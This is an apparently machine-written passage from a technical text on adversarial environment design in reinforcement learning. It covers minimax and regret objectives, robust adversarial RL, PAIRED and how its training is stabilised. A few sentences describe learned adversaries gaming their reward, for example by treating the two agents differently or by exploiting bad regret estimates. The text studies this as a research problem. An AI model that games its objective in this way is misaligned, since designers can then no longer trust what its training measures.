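| Fetch the key first | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.72 |

A policy that fetches the key first succeeds on both levels, but minimax regret selects the policy that fails whenever the door is locked. Arriving late on the unlocked level causes more regret than failing on the locked level, where even the best return is low. Maximin would have selected the policy that fetches the key.

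Changing the reward fixes this. If failures receive 0, the condition requires the reward for the slowest success to be more than half the reward for the fastest. With a success reward of $1 - 0.4\,M/T$, the largest regret is 0.648 for going straight and 0.32 for fetching the key, so minimax regret selects fetching the key. Discounting also matters, because at $\gamma = 0.995$ a reward 250 steps away is worth only 29 per cent of an immediate one. Even a fixed reward for arriving would therefore violate the condition in episodes of that length.

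The third condition fails when two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions, because no policy then succeeds on both.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Minimax adversaries have been used longest in robotics, where the adversary usually applies forces to the robot instead of building its surroundings. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is a force at the robot's feet against its direction of motion. A robot that has learned to withstand any force up to some size should then also cope with a range of modelling errors, without the designer having to list them.

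Their adversary is a second neural network that applies forces to chosen points on the body, such as both feet of a two-legged walker. It sees the same state as the robot at every step and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy for some iterations against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot. The adversary must keep learning because otherwise the robot could adapt to one particular pattern of pushes. Some of what it learned is easy to interpret. For example, when a pole is balanced on a stationary cart, the adversary pushes the pole further in the direction it already leans.

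Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained without any disturbance. On four simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward even when nothing disturbed them in testing. The difference was smaller between the best single policies. Adversarial training raised their reward for the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418) but slightly lowered it for the swimmer and the hopper. Part of the higher average therefore probably came from fewer training runs going badly. When the robots' mass or the floor's friction changed in testing, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward.

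The baseline had met no disturbances, so the experiment can't show that a learned adversary is better than random pushes. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison in a driving simulator. Its trained adversary produced stronger disturbances than random ones and a better training signal. For example, the adversary learned to force the car into the wall on its right. Driving agents that were trained against it and also penalized for risk suffered substantially fewer catastrophes in testing than agents trained without an adversary.

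### What happens when the adversary is too strong

The crucial setting in Pinto and colleagues' method is the size of the adversary's force. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary training, and as the force grows, the robot trains on worse episodes. They warned that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

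Dennis and colleagues showed this on the simulated hopper in 2020. They trained the robot for 100 iterations with no adversary, then added one and raised its torque limit to the robot's full strength over 300 iterations. At full strength, the minimax adversary could make hopping impossible, and it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. An adversary with the same torques but a reward based on regret, which they estimated with a second agent, also lowered the robot's reward but left the task feasible. In tests with changed mass and friction, the robot trained with the regret adversary did better than the one trained with the minimax adversary, which did poorly. The experiment used only one robot, but the cause of the failure is clear, and Pinto and colleagues had trained hoppers successfully with a minimax adversary whose force they limited.

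The maze experiments showed a milder version of the same result. Minimax adversaries built mazes whose goals were often unreachable, and agents trained on them never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random layouts did. The minimax-trained agents reached the goal in 10 per cent of trials on Labyrinth and in none on Maze, much less often than agents whose adversaries were rewarded for regret.

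### Ways of limiting the adversary

The simplest remedy is a fixed limit on the strength of the adversary's disturbances. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) builds such a limit into the agent's estimates of each action's value. The method calculates these values assuming the worst disturbance of strength at most $\epsilon$ at every later step, so there is no separate adversary to train.

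Even with limited forces, minimax training can fail to settle. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, cite earlier work that found it unstable on linear-quadratic control, about the simplest continuous problem there is. Their adversary starts out acting at random and becomes more competent as the agent improves. It chooses disturbance $a$ in state $s$ with probability

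$$\nu(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

where $Q$ is the return the agent can expect after the disturbance. A very large $\alpha$ makes all disturbances equally likely, and as $\alpha$ falls towards zero the adversary settles on the most damaging one. Training therefore begins as something close to domain randomisation and ends as minimax. On simulated walking and navigation tasks this gave better performance and robustness than the 2017 method. It doesn't protect against an adversary that can make the task impossible, however, since the last stage of training is the full minimax game.

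Two papers from 2026 adjust the adversary's strength within an episode. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, argue that pushing a robot that is already falling over teaches it nothing. They pay the adversary

$$r_a = -\left(r_p + R(s)\right)$$

where $r_p$ is the robot's reward and $R(s)$ measures danger, for example how far the torso has sunk below a set height. The adversary thus loses reward whenever the robot is close to failing. On a simulated running task, over five training runs, weakening the attack in dangerous states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring danger, and strengthening it there did severe damage. The price is that the designer has to say what danger looks like for each robot. The two players' rewards also no longer cancel out, so the usual worst-case guarantee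 of a zero-sum equilibrium doesn't carry over.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from almost any disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing impossible, so an attack of fixed strength is either too weak on open ground or too strong on the bridge. They therefore require every attack to preserve a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the best return achievable under the worst attack and the best achievable without attacks. If those returns are 0.2 and 1 from some point, then with $\alpha = 0.3$ the agent must still be able to achieve at least $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.44$.

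This share also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer route if the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in the undisturbed case (0.43 times at $\alpha = 0.3$). But if the worst attack would destroy all reward everywhere, no route is safer than any other by this measure, so the agent keeps to its original route and learns to recover from disturbances rather than avoid them. In deep reinforcement learning, the achievable return is a learned estimate, so the guarantee is only approximate. Even so, training with intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced policies that coped with a wider range of disturbances than those trained at a fixed or randomly drawn strength, without hurting undisturbed performance.

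In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) exclude whole levels without changing the adversary's strength. They call a level feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least $\lambda$ on it, and they heavily penalise the adversary for choosing an infeasible one. Within the feasible levels, the adversary minimises the agent's return as usual.

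Their experiments compare the objectives most directly, because they approximated the equilibrium for each one, which made it less likely that differences came from unstable training. In Lava World, the agent stands on a platform surrounded by lava and looks for a goal it can't see. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and stepping into lava loses 15 points and ends the episode. The goal may itself be in the lava, where the agent can't reach it safely. The minimax adversary always put it there, and the agent learned to jump into the lava at once, since that loses fewer points than searching until time runs out. Domain randomisation taught the same behaviour, because most possible goal positions are in lava. The regret adversary mostly chose goals on the platform, but the resulting agent still did worse than it could have on the least favourable of them. The agent trained with the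 feasibility rule had the best worst-case performance on platform goals.

The feasibility rule optimises that same measure, so its win over regret reflects their different aims as much as their quality. The method also takes a lot of computation, because Lanier and colleagues trained a fresh agent on every candidate level to find out whether the level was feasible. They drew the candidates at random instead of training a network to generate them.

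### Choosing among the objectives

Domain randomisation is the right choice if the designer knows how often each kind of level occurs in use and cares about average performance. In the worked example, if the agent will meet easy levels 95 per cent of the time and hard ones 1 per cent, and a failure does no harm beyond the lost return, policy A is better, and training against an adversary would make the agent worse at its job. This doesn't hold if the frequencies are guesses, or if a rare failure does damage that the reward doesn't include.

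Minimax suits problems where the disturbances are bounded, every level is solvable, and the designer needs to guarantee a minimum return. An example is a drone that must get home on one battery in any wind up to a known speed. If the drone lands safely, it matters little how far its flight fell short of the best possible one. When the best achievable return is the same number $c$ on every level, regret is $c - U_\theta(\pi)$, so minimax and minimax regret pick the same policies. Minimax is then more practical because it doesn't require estimating the best achievable return.

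The two rules can favor different policies when all levels are solvable but differ in difficulty. Suppose the best possible returns on two levels are 1 and 0.3. One policy returns 0.3 on both, and another returns 1 and 0.25. Minimax picks the first, giving up 0.7 on the easier level to gain 0.05 on the harder one. That choice makes sense only if a policy must return at least 0.3 on every level.

Some designers keep a minimax adversary and screen out unsolvable levels by other means. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several new levels at a time, and the adversary keeps the one with the lowest success rate. Hand-written checks test whether the mazes can be solved. The paper mentions regret as a possible future way to avoid unsolvable levels.

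Regret is most useful when the parameter space mixes easy, hard and impossible levels and no quick check can separate them. It removes the adversary's incentive to choose impossible levels, and under the conditions of the 2020 theorem it also guarantees success. The designer has to check that the reward meets those conditions before training, since a large bonus for speed can cancel the guarantee. Calculating regret also requires the best achievable return on each level, which is almost never known. If that return is poorly estimated, the adversary will look for levels where the estimate is wrong.

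## Training an adversary with a protagonist and an antagonist

Since the best achievable return on a level is almost never known, Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train a second agent and use its return instead. They named the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The protagonist is the agent whose policy the designer wants at the end. The antagonist plays the same levels, and the adversary's reward is the difference between the two agents' expected returns:

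$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$$

This difference equals the protagonist's true regret if the antagonist plays level $\theta$ optimally, and underestimates it otherwise. On an unsolvable maze both agents get 0, so the adversary gets no reward for building one, and nobody has to check whether a maze has a route to the goal.

### One round of training

In the maze, a round of PAIRED goes like this:

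1. The adversary builds a maze $\theta$ by choosing 52 squares one after another. It gets no reward while it builds.
2. The protagonist plays the maze several times with its current policy, and so does the antagonist.
3. The program estimates the regret from the returns of these episodes.
4. The program updates all three networks. The adversary's update makes mazes with high regret more likely, the protagonist's lowers the regret, and the antagonist's raises it.

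Dennis and colleagues trained all three networks with PPO, though the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran 30 environments in parallel to collect the episodes for each update. The protagonist and antagonist have the same architecture but start from different random weights. Neither observes the other agent or its score.

Both agents have to face the same $\theta$, since otherwise the adversary could give the antagonist easy levels and the protagonist hard ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes something like this happening on a robotics task where the adversary could change a joint's resistance during the episode. The adversary apparently learned to tell the agents apart and applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist.

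The antagonist has no built-in advantage over the protagonist. They differ only in their random weights and in the adversary's reward, which adds the antagonist's return and subtracts the protagonist's. The antagonist can still earn higher returns, because the adversary comes to favor levels on which the antagonist happens to do better. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) recorded both agents' returns during maze training, and the antagonist earned more than the protagonist.

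### Estimating regret from a few episodes

Expected returns are unknown too, so the program has to estimate the regret from the episodes the agents have just played. Dennis and colleagues take the antagonist's best return and subtract the protagonist's average. With $M$ episodes for each agent, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, write this as

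$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_i R^A_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R^P_m$$

where $R^A_i$ is the antagonist's return in its $i$-th episode and $R^P_m$ the protagonist's in its $m$-th. Suppose each agent plays a maze four times:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | best: 0.8 |
| Protagonist | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | average: 0.2 |

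The adversary's reward for the maze is the estimate, $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the maze had been unsolvable, all eight returns would have been 0, so the reward would have been 0 too.

Subtracting one average from the other would have given only 0.325. That is a worse estimate of the regret, because the antagonist's third episode proves that a return of 0.8 is possible in this maze, and its failure in the first episode doesn't change that. Dennis and colleagues found that using the maximum made the adversary's reward less noisy and a more accurate measure of whether a level was difficult but solvable. The estimate can still be negative, if the protagonist's average is above the antagonist's best return. In the settings that worked best in their maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues replaced negative estimates with 0.

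The formula has a quirk, however. Suppose the two agents have identical policies, and each succeeds half the time, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. There is no difference between them to measure. But the antagonist has four tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.5^4 = 0.9375$. The protagonist averages 0.5, so the adversary's expected reward is 0.4375. For a success rate $p$ and $M$ episodes, the expected reward is

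$$1 - (1-p)^M - p$$

With four episodes this is largest, at about 0.47, when both agents succeed 37 per cent of the time.

How far 0.4375 is from the true regret depends on why the agents fail. In an ordinary maze, where a given sequence of moves always has the same result, a good enough agent can solve any solvable level every time. The protagonist's true regret is then 0.5, so the estimate is slightly too low. As the agents become more reliable, the adversary's reward from that maze shrinks, as it should. But if the level contains a bridge that collapses half the time whatever the robot does, the best achievable average return is 0.5 and the true regret is 0. The adversary still earns 0.4375 on average. Training cannot reduce that reward, so the adversary can keep earning it by building such bridges. Playing more episodes per level increases the error, because the antagonist is then almost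 certain to cross at least once.

### What the two agents maximise

In the original algorithm, the protagonist's reward is the negative of the regret and the antagonist's reward is the regret. Jiang and colleagues later described the algorithm with the protagonist and antagonist each maximising their own return, so that only the adversary trains on regret. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes it the same way.

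On a fixed level, minimizing regret gives the protagonist the same incentives as maximizing its own return. The negative of the regret is $U_\theta(\pi^P) - U_\theta(\pi^A)$, and the protagonist can't affect the second term. In the example above, subtracting the antagonist's best return from each of the protagonist's changes 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.3 to −0.8, −0.3, −0.8 and −0.5. The second episode is still 0.5 better than the first and 0.2 better than the fourth. Since a policy-gradient update depends on how much better one action turned out than another, subtracting a constant doesn't change the update on average. The same reasoning applies to the antagonist.

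In practice the two versions behaved differently. An agent that reached the goal and then received a negative reward would learn to avoid the goal, so Dennis and colleagues spread the subtraction over the episode. If the other agent's best return was $c$ and an episode may last $T$ steps, $c/T$ is subtracted at each step, so an agent that arrives early loses less than one that arrives late. With $c = 0.8$ and 250 steps allowed, the return is 0.66 for arriving on step 50 and −0.36 for arriving on step 200, a difference of 1.02. Under the ordinary maze reward the difference is 0.54. A faster success still earns a higher return than a slower one, and any success earns more than a failure, but speed affects the return almost twice as much.

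The subtracted number also varies between levels and depends partly on the other agent's luck. Neither agent can observe any of this. Dennis and colleagues suspected that this noise was why agents trained on regret learned to solve less complex mazes than agents trained on their own returns. The evidence is mixed, though, because the agents that produced their results on unfamiliar mazes had trained on regret.

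### Why the levels become harder

If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary earns most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain this in a blog post, *PAIRED*, with the example of a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores 0 on every level. The regret on a level is then the antagonist's return, which is highest when the goal takes the fewest steps to reach.

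With the maze reward of $1 - 0.9\,M/T$ for arriving on step $M$ of $T = 250$, and leaving out the discount, the adversary's reward for four mazes would be:

| Protagonist's ability | 20-step route | 80-step route | 160-step route | No route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves none of them | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Solves the 20-step maze | 0 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Solves the 20-step and 80-step mazes | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

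The adversary therefore starts with the 20-step maze and moves on to longer ones as the protagonist learns. No one has to write a schedule or define difficulty. If the protagonist later can no longer solve the short maze, regret on that maze rises again and the adversary is rewarded for returning to it.

The table makes the stages look more separate than they would be. The adversary switches to the 80-step maze before the protagonist has mastered the short one. Once the protagonist solves the short maze more than 23 per cent of the time, the average regret there falls below 0.71, and the 80-step maze gives the adversary a higher return. The adversary may then alternate between the two while the protagonist is still learning both. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild oscillation of this general kind in their training curves. The adversary's return fell as the protagonist adapted, until the adversary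 found new layouts on which the agents' performance differed again.

A real antagonist also starts out far from perfect, which further limits the difficulty of the levels. A maze that neither agent can solve yet has an estimated regret of 0, just like a maze with no route, so the adversary gains nothing by building it until the antagonist can solve it at least occasionally. This limit matters most when the reward has little or no speed bonus. With a reward of $1 - 0.4\,M/T$, which is flat enough for the success guarantee to hold, the 20-step maze is worth only 1.3 times as much to the adversary as the 160-step one, compared with 2.2 times under the original reward. Flattening the reward to protect the guarantee therefore weakens the adversary's preference for easy levels, and the designer depends more on the antagonist's limits to keep the levels manageable.

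### What an equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED produces a minimax regret policy if training ends in the right kind of equilibrium. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist must also be playing a joint best response to the protagonist, meaning that the two could not do better even if they both changed what they were doing at once. The protagonist's policy then satisfies

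$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\pi^A,\, \theta} \left[U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as one player that chooses a level and a rival policy together. The protagonist loses whatever this combined player gains, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. Under the joint condition, the combined player is making a best response, so it and the protagonist are in equilibrium. By the minimax theorem, the protagonist's strategy then minimizes the combined player's largest possible gain. On any level, the gain is largest when the rival policy is the best one for that level, so the largest gain equals the protagonist's true regret.

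An ordinary Nash equilibrium of the three players isn't enough. Suppose the adversary can add locked doors and keys to its mazes but has only built mazes without doors, which both agents solve perfectly while ignoring keys. If the adversary alone adds a locked door, both agents fail and it still earns 0. If the antagonist alone learns to use keys, it gains nothing, because there are no doors to open. So no player can improve by changing its behaviour alone, and the protagonist never learns to open a door. The joint condition rules out this equilibrium because the adversary and antagonist would gain a large regret if they added doors and learned to use keys at the same time.

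Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues could still prove that, in any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist can always copy the antagonist's policy, which would bring the regret to 0, so the regret at equilibrium cannot be above 0. If some other level gave a positive regret, the adversary would switch to it. This guarantee holds in the example with the doors, but it is of little use there because both agents fail at every door. How useful it is in general depends on how good the antagonist is. Gur and colleagues point out that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't continue to train the protagonist. If training doesn't converge, even this weaker guarantee doesn't apply to the policy it produces.

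Another difficulty is that the difference between the two agents' returns can underestimate the protagonist's regret when no single policy is best on every level. In the earlier fork, the robot can search only one branch, and the goal is worth 0.9 on the left and 0.3 on the right. Its regret is 0.3 if it searches left when the goal is on the right, and 0.9 if it searches right when the goal is on the left. The minimax regret policy searches left three-quarters of the time, and its expected regret is 0.225 in either case. For the difference in returns to reach 0.225, the antagonist would have to search left exactly when the goal is there, but it can't observe where the goal is. If it searches left with some fixed probability, the protagonist can do the same, and the difference in expected returns is 0 on both levels even though the protagonist's true regret isn't.

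Taking the antagonist's best episode partly solves this problem. The goal stays in the same branch for all four episodes, so an antagonist that varies its choice will probably search the correct branch at least once, and its best return shows what was possible. But the theorems are about expected returns, so they no longer describe the game exactly. The protagonist can't always bring the adversary's reward down to 0 by copying the antagonist, because two identical policies that succeed half the time still give the adversary an average reward of 0.4375.

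### Letting the agents swap roles

If progress depends so much on the antagonist, one might let whichever agent is currently better play that part. Dennis and colleagues tried this under the name Flexible PAIRED, and Gur and colleagues adopted it for training agents to use websites. For two agents with returns $R^A$ and $R^P$, the adversary's reward is

$$\max(R^A, R^P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|R^A - R^P\right|$$

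The adversary now earns a reward for any difference in performance between the agents, whichever one does better. If one agent gets stuck, the other can keep improving and set a higher standard for it to reach. But the adversary no longer has a fixed partner to coordinate with, so the minimax regret theorem doesn't apply.

Experimental results for Flexible PAIRED conflict. In the mazes, Dennis and colleagues found that it and a version that took the best of a population of agents both did worse than a fixed antagonist, though both still did better than randomisation and a minimax adversary on the hardest test mazes. They attributed the weaker results to the loss of coordination. On websites, Gur and colleagues found that their flexible version clearly outperformed the original. Their adversary assembles pages from 40 components, such as navigation bars and forms, and the agents have to fill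 in the right fields. Jaques and Dennis report a success rate of 75 per cent on standard web tasks, four times that of the strongest competing curriculum.

However, part of the gain on websites must come from another change. On a page with many possible actions and only one correct one, both agents fail at first and their returns are nearly equal, so regret gives the adversary almost no training signal. Gur and colleagues therefore rewarded the adversary for making pages more complex when the agents were succeeding and penalized it for doing so when they weren't. The 75 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of swapping roles alone.

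### The maze experiments

In the original maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and a minimax adversary. To approximate POET, the earlier terrain generator, they also trained a population of three minimax adversaries with a population of three agents. They trained each method from five random seeds.

The first measure was how complex the mazes became. PAIRED's adversary began with few blocks and short routes and gradually increased both, and its protagonists learned to solve mazes with much longer routes than the other agents could. The minimax adversaries, whether single or in a population, ended up making mazes about as complex as those made by randomisation.

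The hardest unfamiliar test layouts were Labyrinth, which is a spiral, and Maze, a branching layout in which the robot has to back out of dead ends. PAIRED's protagonists had success rates of 40 per cent on Labyrinth and 18 per cent on Maze, compared with 10 per cent and 0 for minimax agents and 0 on both for agents trained with randomisation. Dennis and colleagues argue that the protagonists succeeded because small patches of the adversary's levels look much like patches of a real maze, and the robot never sees more than a small patch.

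The 18 per cent success rate on Maze is nine successes in 50 trials. Each training run had ten trials, so a single good run could account for all nine.

The comparison with randomisation also turned out to be unfair. Jiang and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original paper, disclosed in 2021 that the random layouts had contained 25 blocks, while PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, randomisation did better than PAIRED, and after about 500 million training steps its agents solved almost all the test mazes. Random layouts with 50 blocks rarely contain complete corridors, but they evidently have enough structure for an agent to learn from.

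Jiang and colleagues then limited every method to 25 blocks, which makes random layouts less useful, and trained ten runs of each for 250 million steps. The table gives average returns on three of their eight test mazes and across all eight:

| | Randomisation | Minimax adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
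| All eight mazes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The difference on Labyrinth between PAIRED and randomisation is no larger than the standard error of either figure. The robot saw 7 by 7 squares instead of the 5 by 5 used in the 2020 experiment, where the PAIRED agents had trained for 3 billion steps, twelve times as long. Despite these differences, PAIRED again did better than the minimax adversary, but its advantage over randomisation was not reproduced. The maze results remain good evidence that regret is a better reward for the adversary than the negative of the agent's return, but they don't show that training an adversary is worth the effort.

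PAIRED takes a lot of computation because it trains three networks and has two agents play every maze. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 250 million steps took about 160 hours with PAIRED, 50 with a minimax adversary and 40 with randomisation. Storing useful levels and replaying them has largely replaced PAIRED, and *PACE* (2026) presents this approach as a response to the inefficiency of training an antagonist.

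## How the two agents' policies go wrong and how training is stabilised

PAIRED did poorly in the later maze experiments partly because its training often goes wrong. Each of its three networks depends on the other two for training, so a fault in one soon affects the others.

An agent improves at a skill only while the levels require it. If the adversary stops building mazes with dead ends, neither agent practises backing out of them, and later updates may erase what they had learned. The adversary also gets the most reward from levels where the antagonist outperforms the protagonist, so both agents tend to train on levels where the protagonist is weak and the antagonist is strong.

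A small early lead by one agent over the other can grow quickly. Suppose success on a level depends on a single choice, which an agent gets right with probability $p$. Under a plain policy gradient, $p$ rises at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. An agent that succeeds one time in ten therefore improves about 21 times as fast as one that succeeds one time in fifty, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. The slower agent would eventually catch up on a fixed set of levels, but in PAIRED the levels keep changing, so whether it catches up depends on what the adversary builds next.

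### Four failures and their signs

| Failure | What happens | Sign in the training curves |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist falls behind | The antagonist gets ahead through some quirk, and the adversary keeps building levels that reward the quirk | The antagonist's return is high, the protagonist's is low and flat, and the levels get simpler |
| The antagonist lags | Neither agent solves the harder levels, or the protagonist is the better of the two | The adversary's reward stays near zero and the levels stop getting harder |
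| The adversary's policy collapses | The adversary builds a few similar levels over and over | The entropy of its policy drops early |
| The adversary learns too slowly | One reward has to train dozens of placements | Its entropy stays close to the maximum and its levels look random |

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. If the adversary picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The entropy is 5.13 for an adversary that chooses evenly among 169 squares and 1.10 for one that chooses evenly among three.

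The adversary receives one reward for all 52 placements in a maze, so a policy-gradient update makes every choice more or less likely together, although perhaps only three or four of them mattered. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that blocks in parts of the maze the agent never sees don't affect the reward, so updating those choices adds only noise. The reward for a given maze also changes as the agents learn, so the adversary has to keep relearning which mazes are rewarded most.

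### The car-racing failure

In 2021 Jiang and colleagues saw the protagonist fall behind in a car-racing game. Each track is a closed curve defined by 12 control points, which the adversary places one at a time on a 10 by 10 grid. The driver sees the car from above. It earns a share of 1,000 points for each piece of the track it reaches and loses 0.1 points per time step. The researchers trained ten runs of each method for 5 million steps and tested the drivers on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, whose shapes are too complex to reproduce with 12 control points.

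PAIRED's protagonists averaged 26 points, compared with 341 for drivers trained on random tracks. (The paper reports 19, but its figures for the 20 circuits average 26.) On nine circuits the average was below zero because the car covered so little track that the time penalty outweighed the points. The adversary's tracks became simpler during training, and by the end the protagonist could no longer drive even the game's original tracks, which are easier than the Formula One circuits.

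Mediratta and colleagues examined the same failure in 2023. Track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million steps. After 5 million, the protagonist still couldn't get round simple, nearly circular tracks. The antagonist drove them well, though it had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

The adversary's preference for easy levels, normally an advantage of PAIRED, explains why training stayed stuck. Suppose the antagonist scores 900 on a round track and 600 on one with hairpin bends, while the protagonist scores 100 and 50. The adversary's reward is 800 for the round track and 550 for the hairpins, so it builds round tracks. The protagonist didn't learn to drive them, so the adversary had no incentive to build anything else. The three players were not in equilibrium, because the protagonist would have scored higher with the antagonist's policy, but gradient updates never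 moved it to that policy.

Replaying stored levels as part of PAIRED raised the average to 293, which is still below the result for random tracks.

### The 2023 stabilisation study

Mediratta and colleagues tested whether PAIRED could compete with replay methods if they fixed its training. They focused on two problems, the collapse of the adversary's entropy and the protagonist falling behind, and tried three remedies.

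The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective that PPO maximises. The earlier car and maze experiments had used no bonus for PAIRED. Mediratta and colleagues used one for all three networks, usually with a larger coefficient for the adversary. The coefficients were 0.1 for the adversary and 0.05 for the agents in car racing, and 0.01 or 0.05 for the adversary and 0.005 for the agents in the mazes.

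Another remedy makes the protagonist imitate the antagonist. Every 5 to 25 updates, training adds a penalty for the difference between their policies:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi^A(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^A(a \mid s)}{\pi^P(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. If the antagonist brakes before a bend 90 per cent of the time and the protagonist only 20 per cent, the penalty is 1.15. It falls to 0.37 if the protagonist brakes half the time. The average is over situations the protagonist itself reaches, so even a protagonist that has never completed a lap learns what the antagonist would have done there. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

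Mediratta and colleagues also tried replacing the adversary's network with a program that generates random levels, keeps those where the two agents' returns differ most, and makes random edits to them. This leaves no adversary policy to collapse and no need to work out which placement earned the reward.

The table gives average points on the 20 circuits over ten runs and average success rates on 12 test mazes over five runs. In one maze setting, the adversary could place up to 25 blocks, and in the other, the limit varied at random from 0 to 60.

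| | Car racing | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With one-way copying | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| With two-way copying | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Replay method used for comparison | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

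The entropy bonus was the only remedy that clearly helped in all three settings when used alone. In car racing, it accounted for most of the recovery and stopped the decline in track complexity. In the mazes, it reversed a trend in which PAIRED's adversary used fewer and fewer blocks until many mazes were almost empty.

Copying had mixed effects. With 25 blocks, either kind of copying alone left the agents slightly worse than plain PAIRED, while one-way copying with the entropy bonus was the best variant. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that two-way copying did less well there because the two agents' returns were already close, so the antagonist had little to gain from imitating the protagonist. In car racing, two-way copying did better than one-way, surprisingly, since it makes the stronger driver imitate the weaker one. It may have helped by closing the gap between the agents from both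 sides, so that the adversary had to look for harder tracks. In principle, copying can also make the antagonist less useful, because the antagonist helps only as long as it can do things the protagonist can't.

In car racing, the best version of PAIRED beat the replay method by much more than the standard errors. Mediratta and colleagues tuned their settings on three of the 20 test circuits, but leaving those out hardly changes the comparison (639 against 525). In the mazes, no version with a learned adversary beat replay. The differences among the better versions in the last column are too small to rank them, since the result for the entropy bonus alone has a standard error of 0.13.

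Random editing had a success rate of 0.50 in the mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, about the same as the entropy bonus. Its success rate fell to 0.36 when the adversary's reward allowed the two agents to swap roles. On a two-legged walking task, random editing did better than plain PAIRED but worse than a replay method that also edits levels.

Mediratta and colleagues then combined the remedies in a smaller experiment in the mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, using ten runs and no further tuning. Random editing with one-way copying scored 0.79 and the replay method scored 0.75, but this difference means little, because the replay method had scored 0.61 in the experiment with five runs. Adding the entropy bonus to random editing with one-way copying lowered its score from 0.79 to 0.61. A random editor has no policy for the bonus to act on, so the bonus could affect only the two agents. This suggests that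 in the earlier experiments it helped mainly through the adversary.

The paper's car-racing scores support its case for learned adversaries, but its best maze result came from a version without one. Mead and colleagues later found that learned adversaries produced too little variety even with a large entropy bonus, and they report that such methods still tend to perform worse than replay.

Their own remedy for the sparse reward is to have the adversary fill in each part of the maze only when the robot is about to see it. For each part, the adversary earns a reward based on the steps the robot takes before the next part appears. With a new estimate of regret, this method matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did much better in large ones, where random generation seldom produces a useful level. But it also lets the adversary react to the robot. At a fork, the adversary could wait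 until the robot had entered one branch and then put the goal in the other, which no maze fixed in advance could do every time.

### Why an equilibrium theorem does not guarantee convergence

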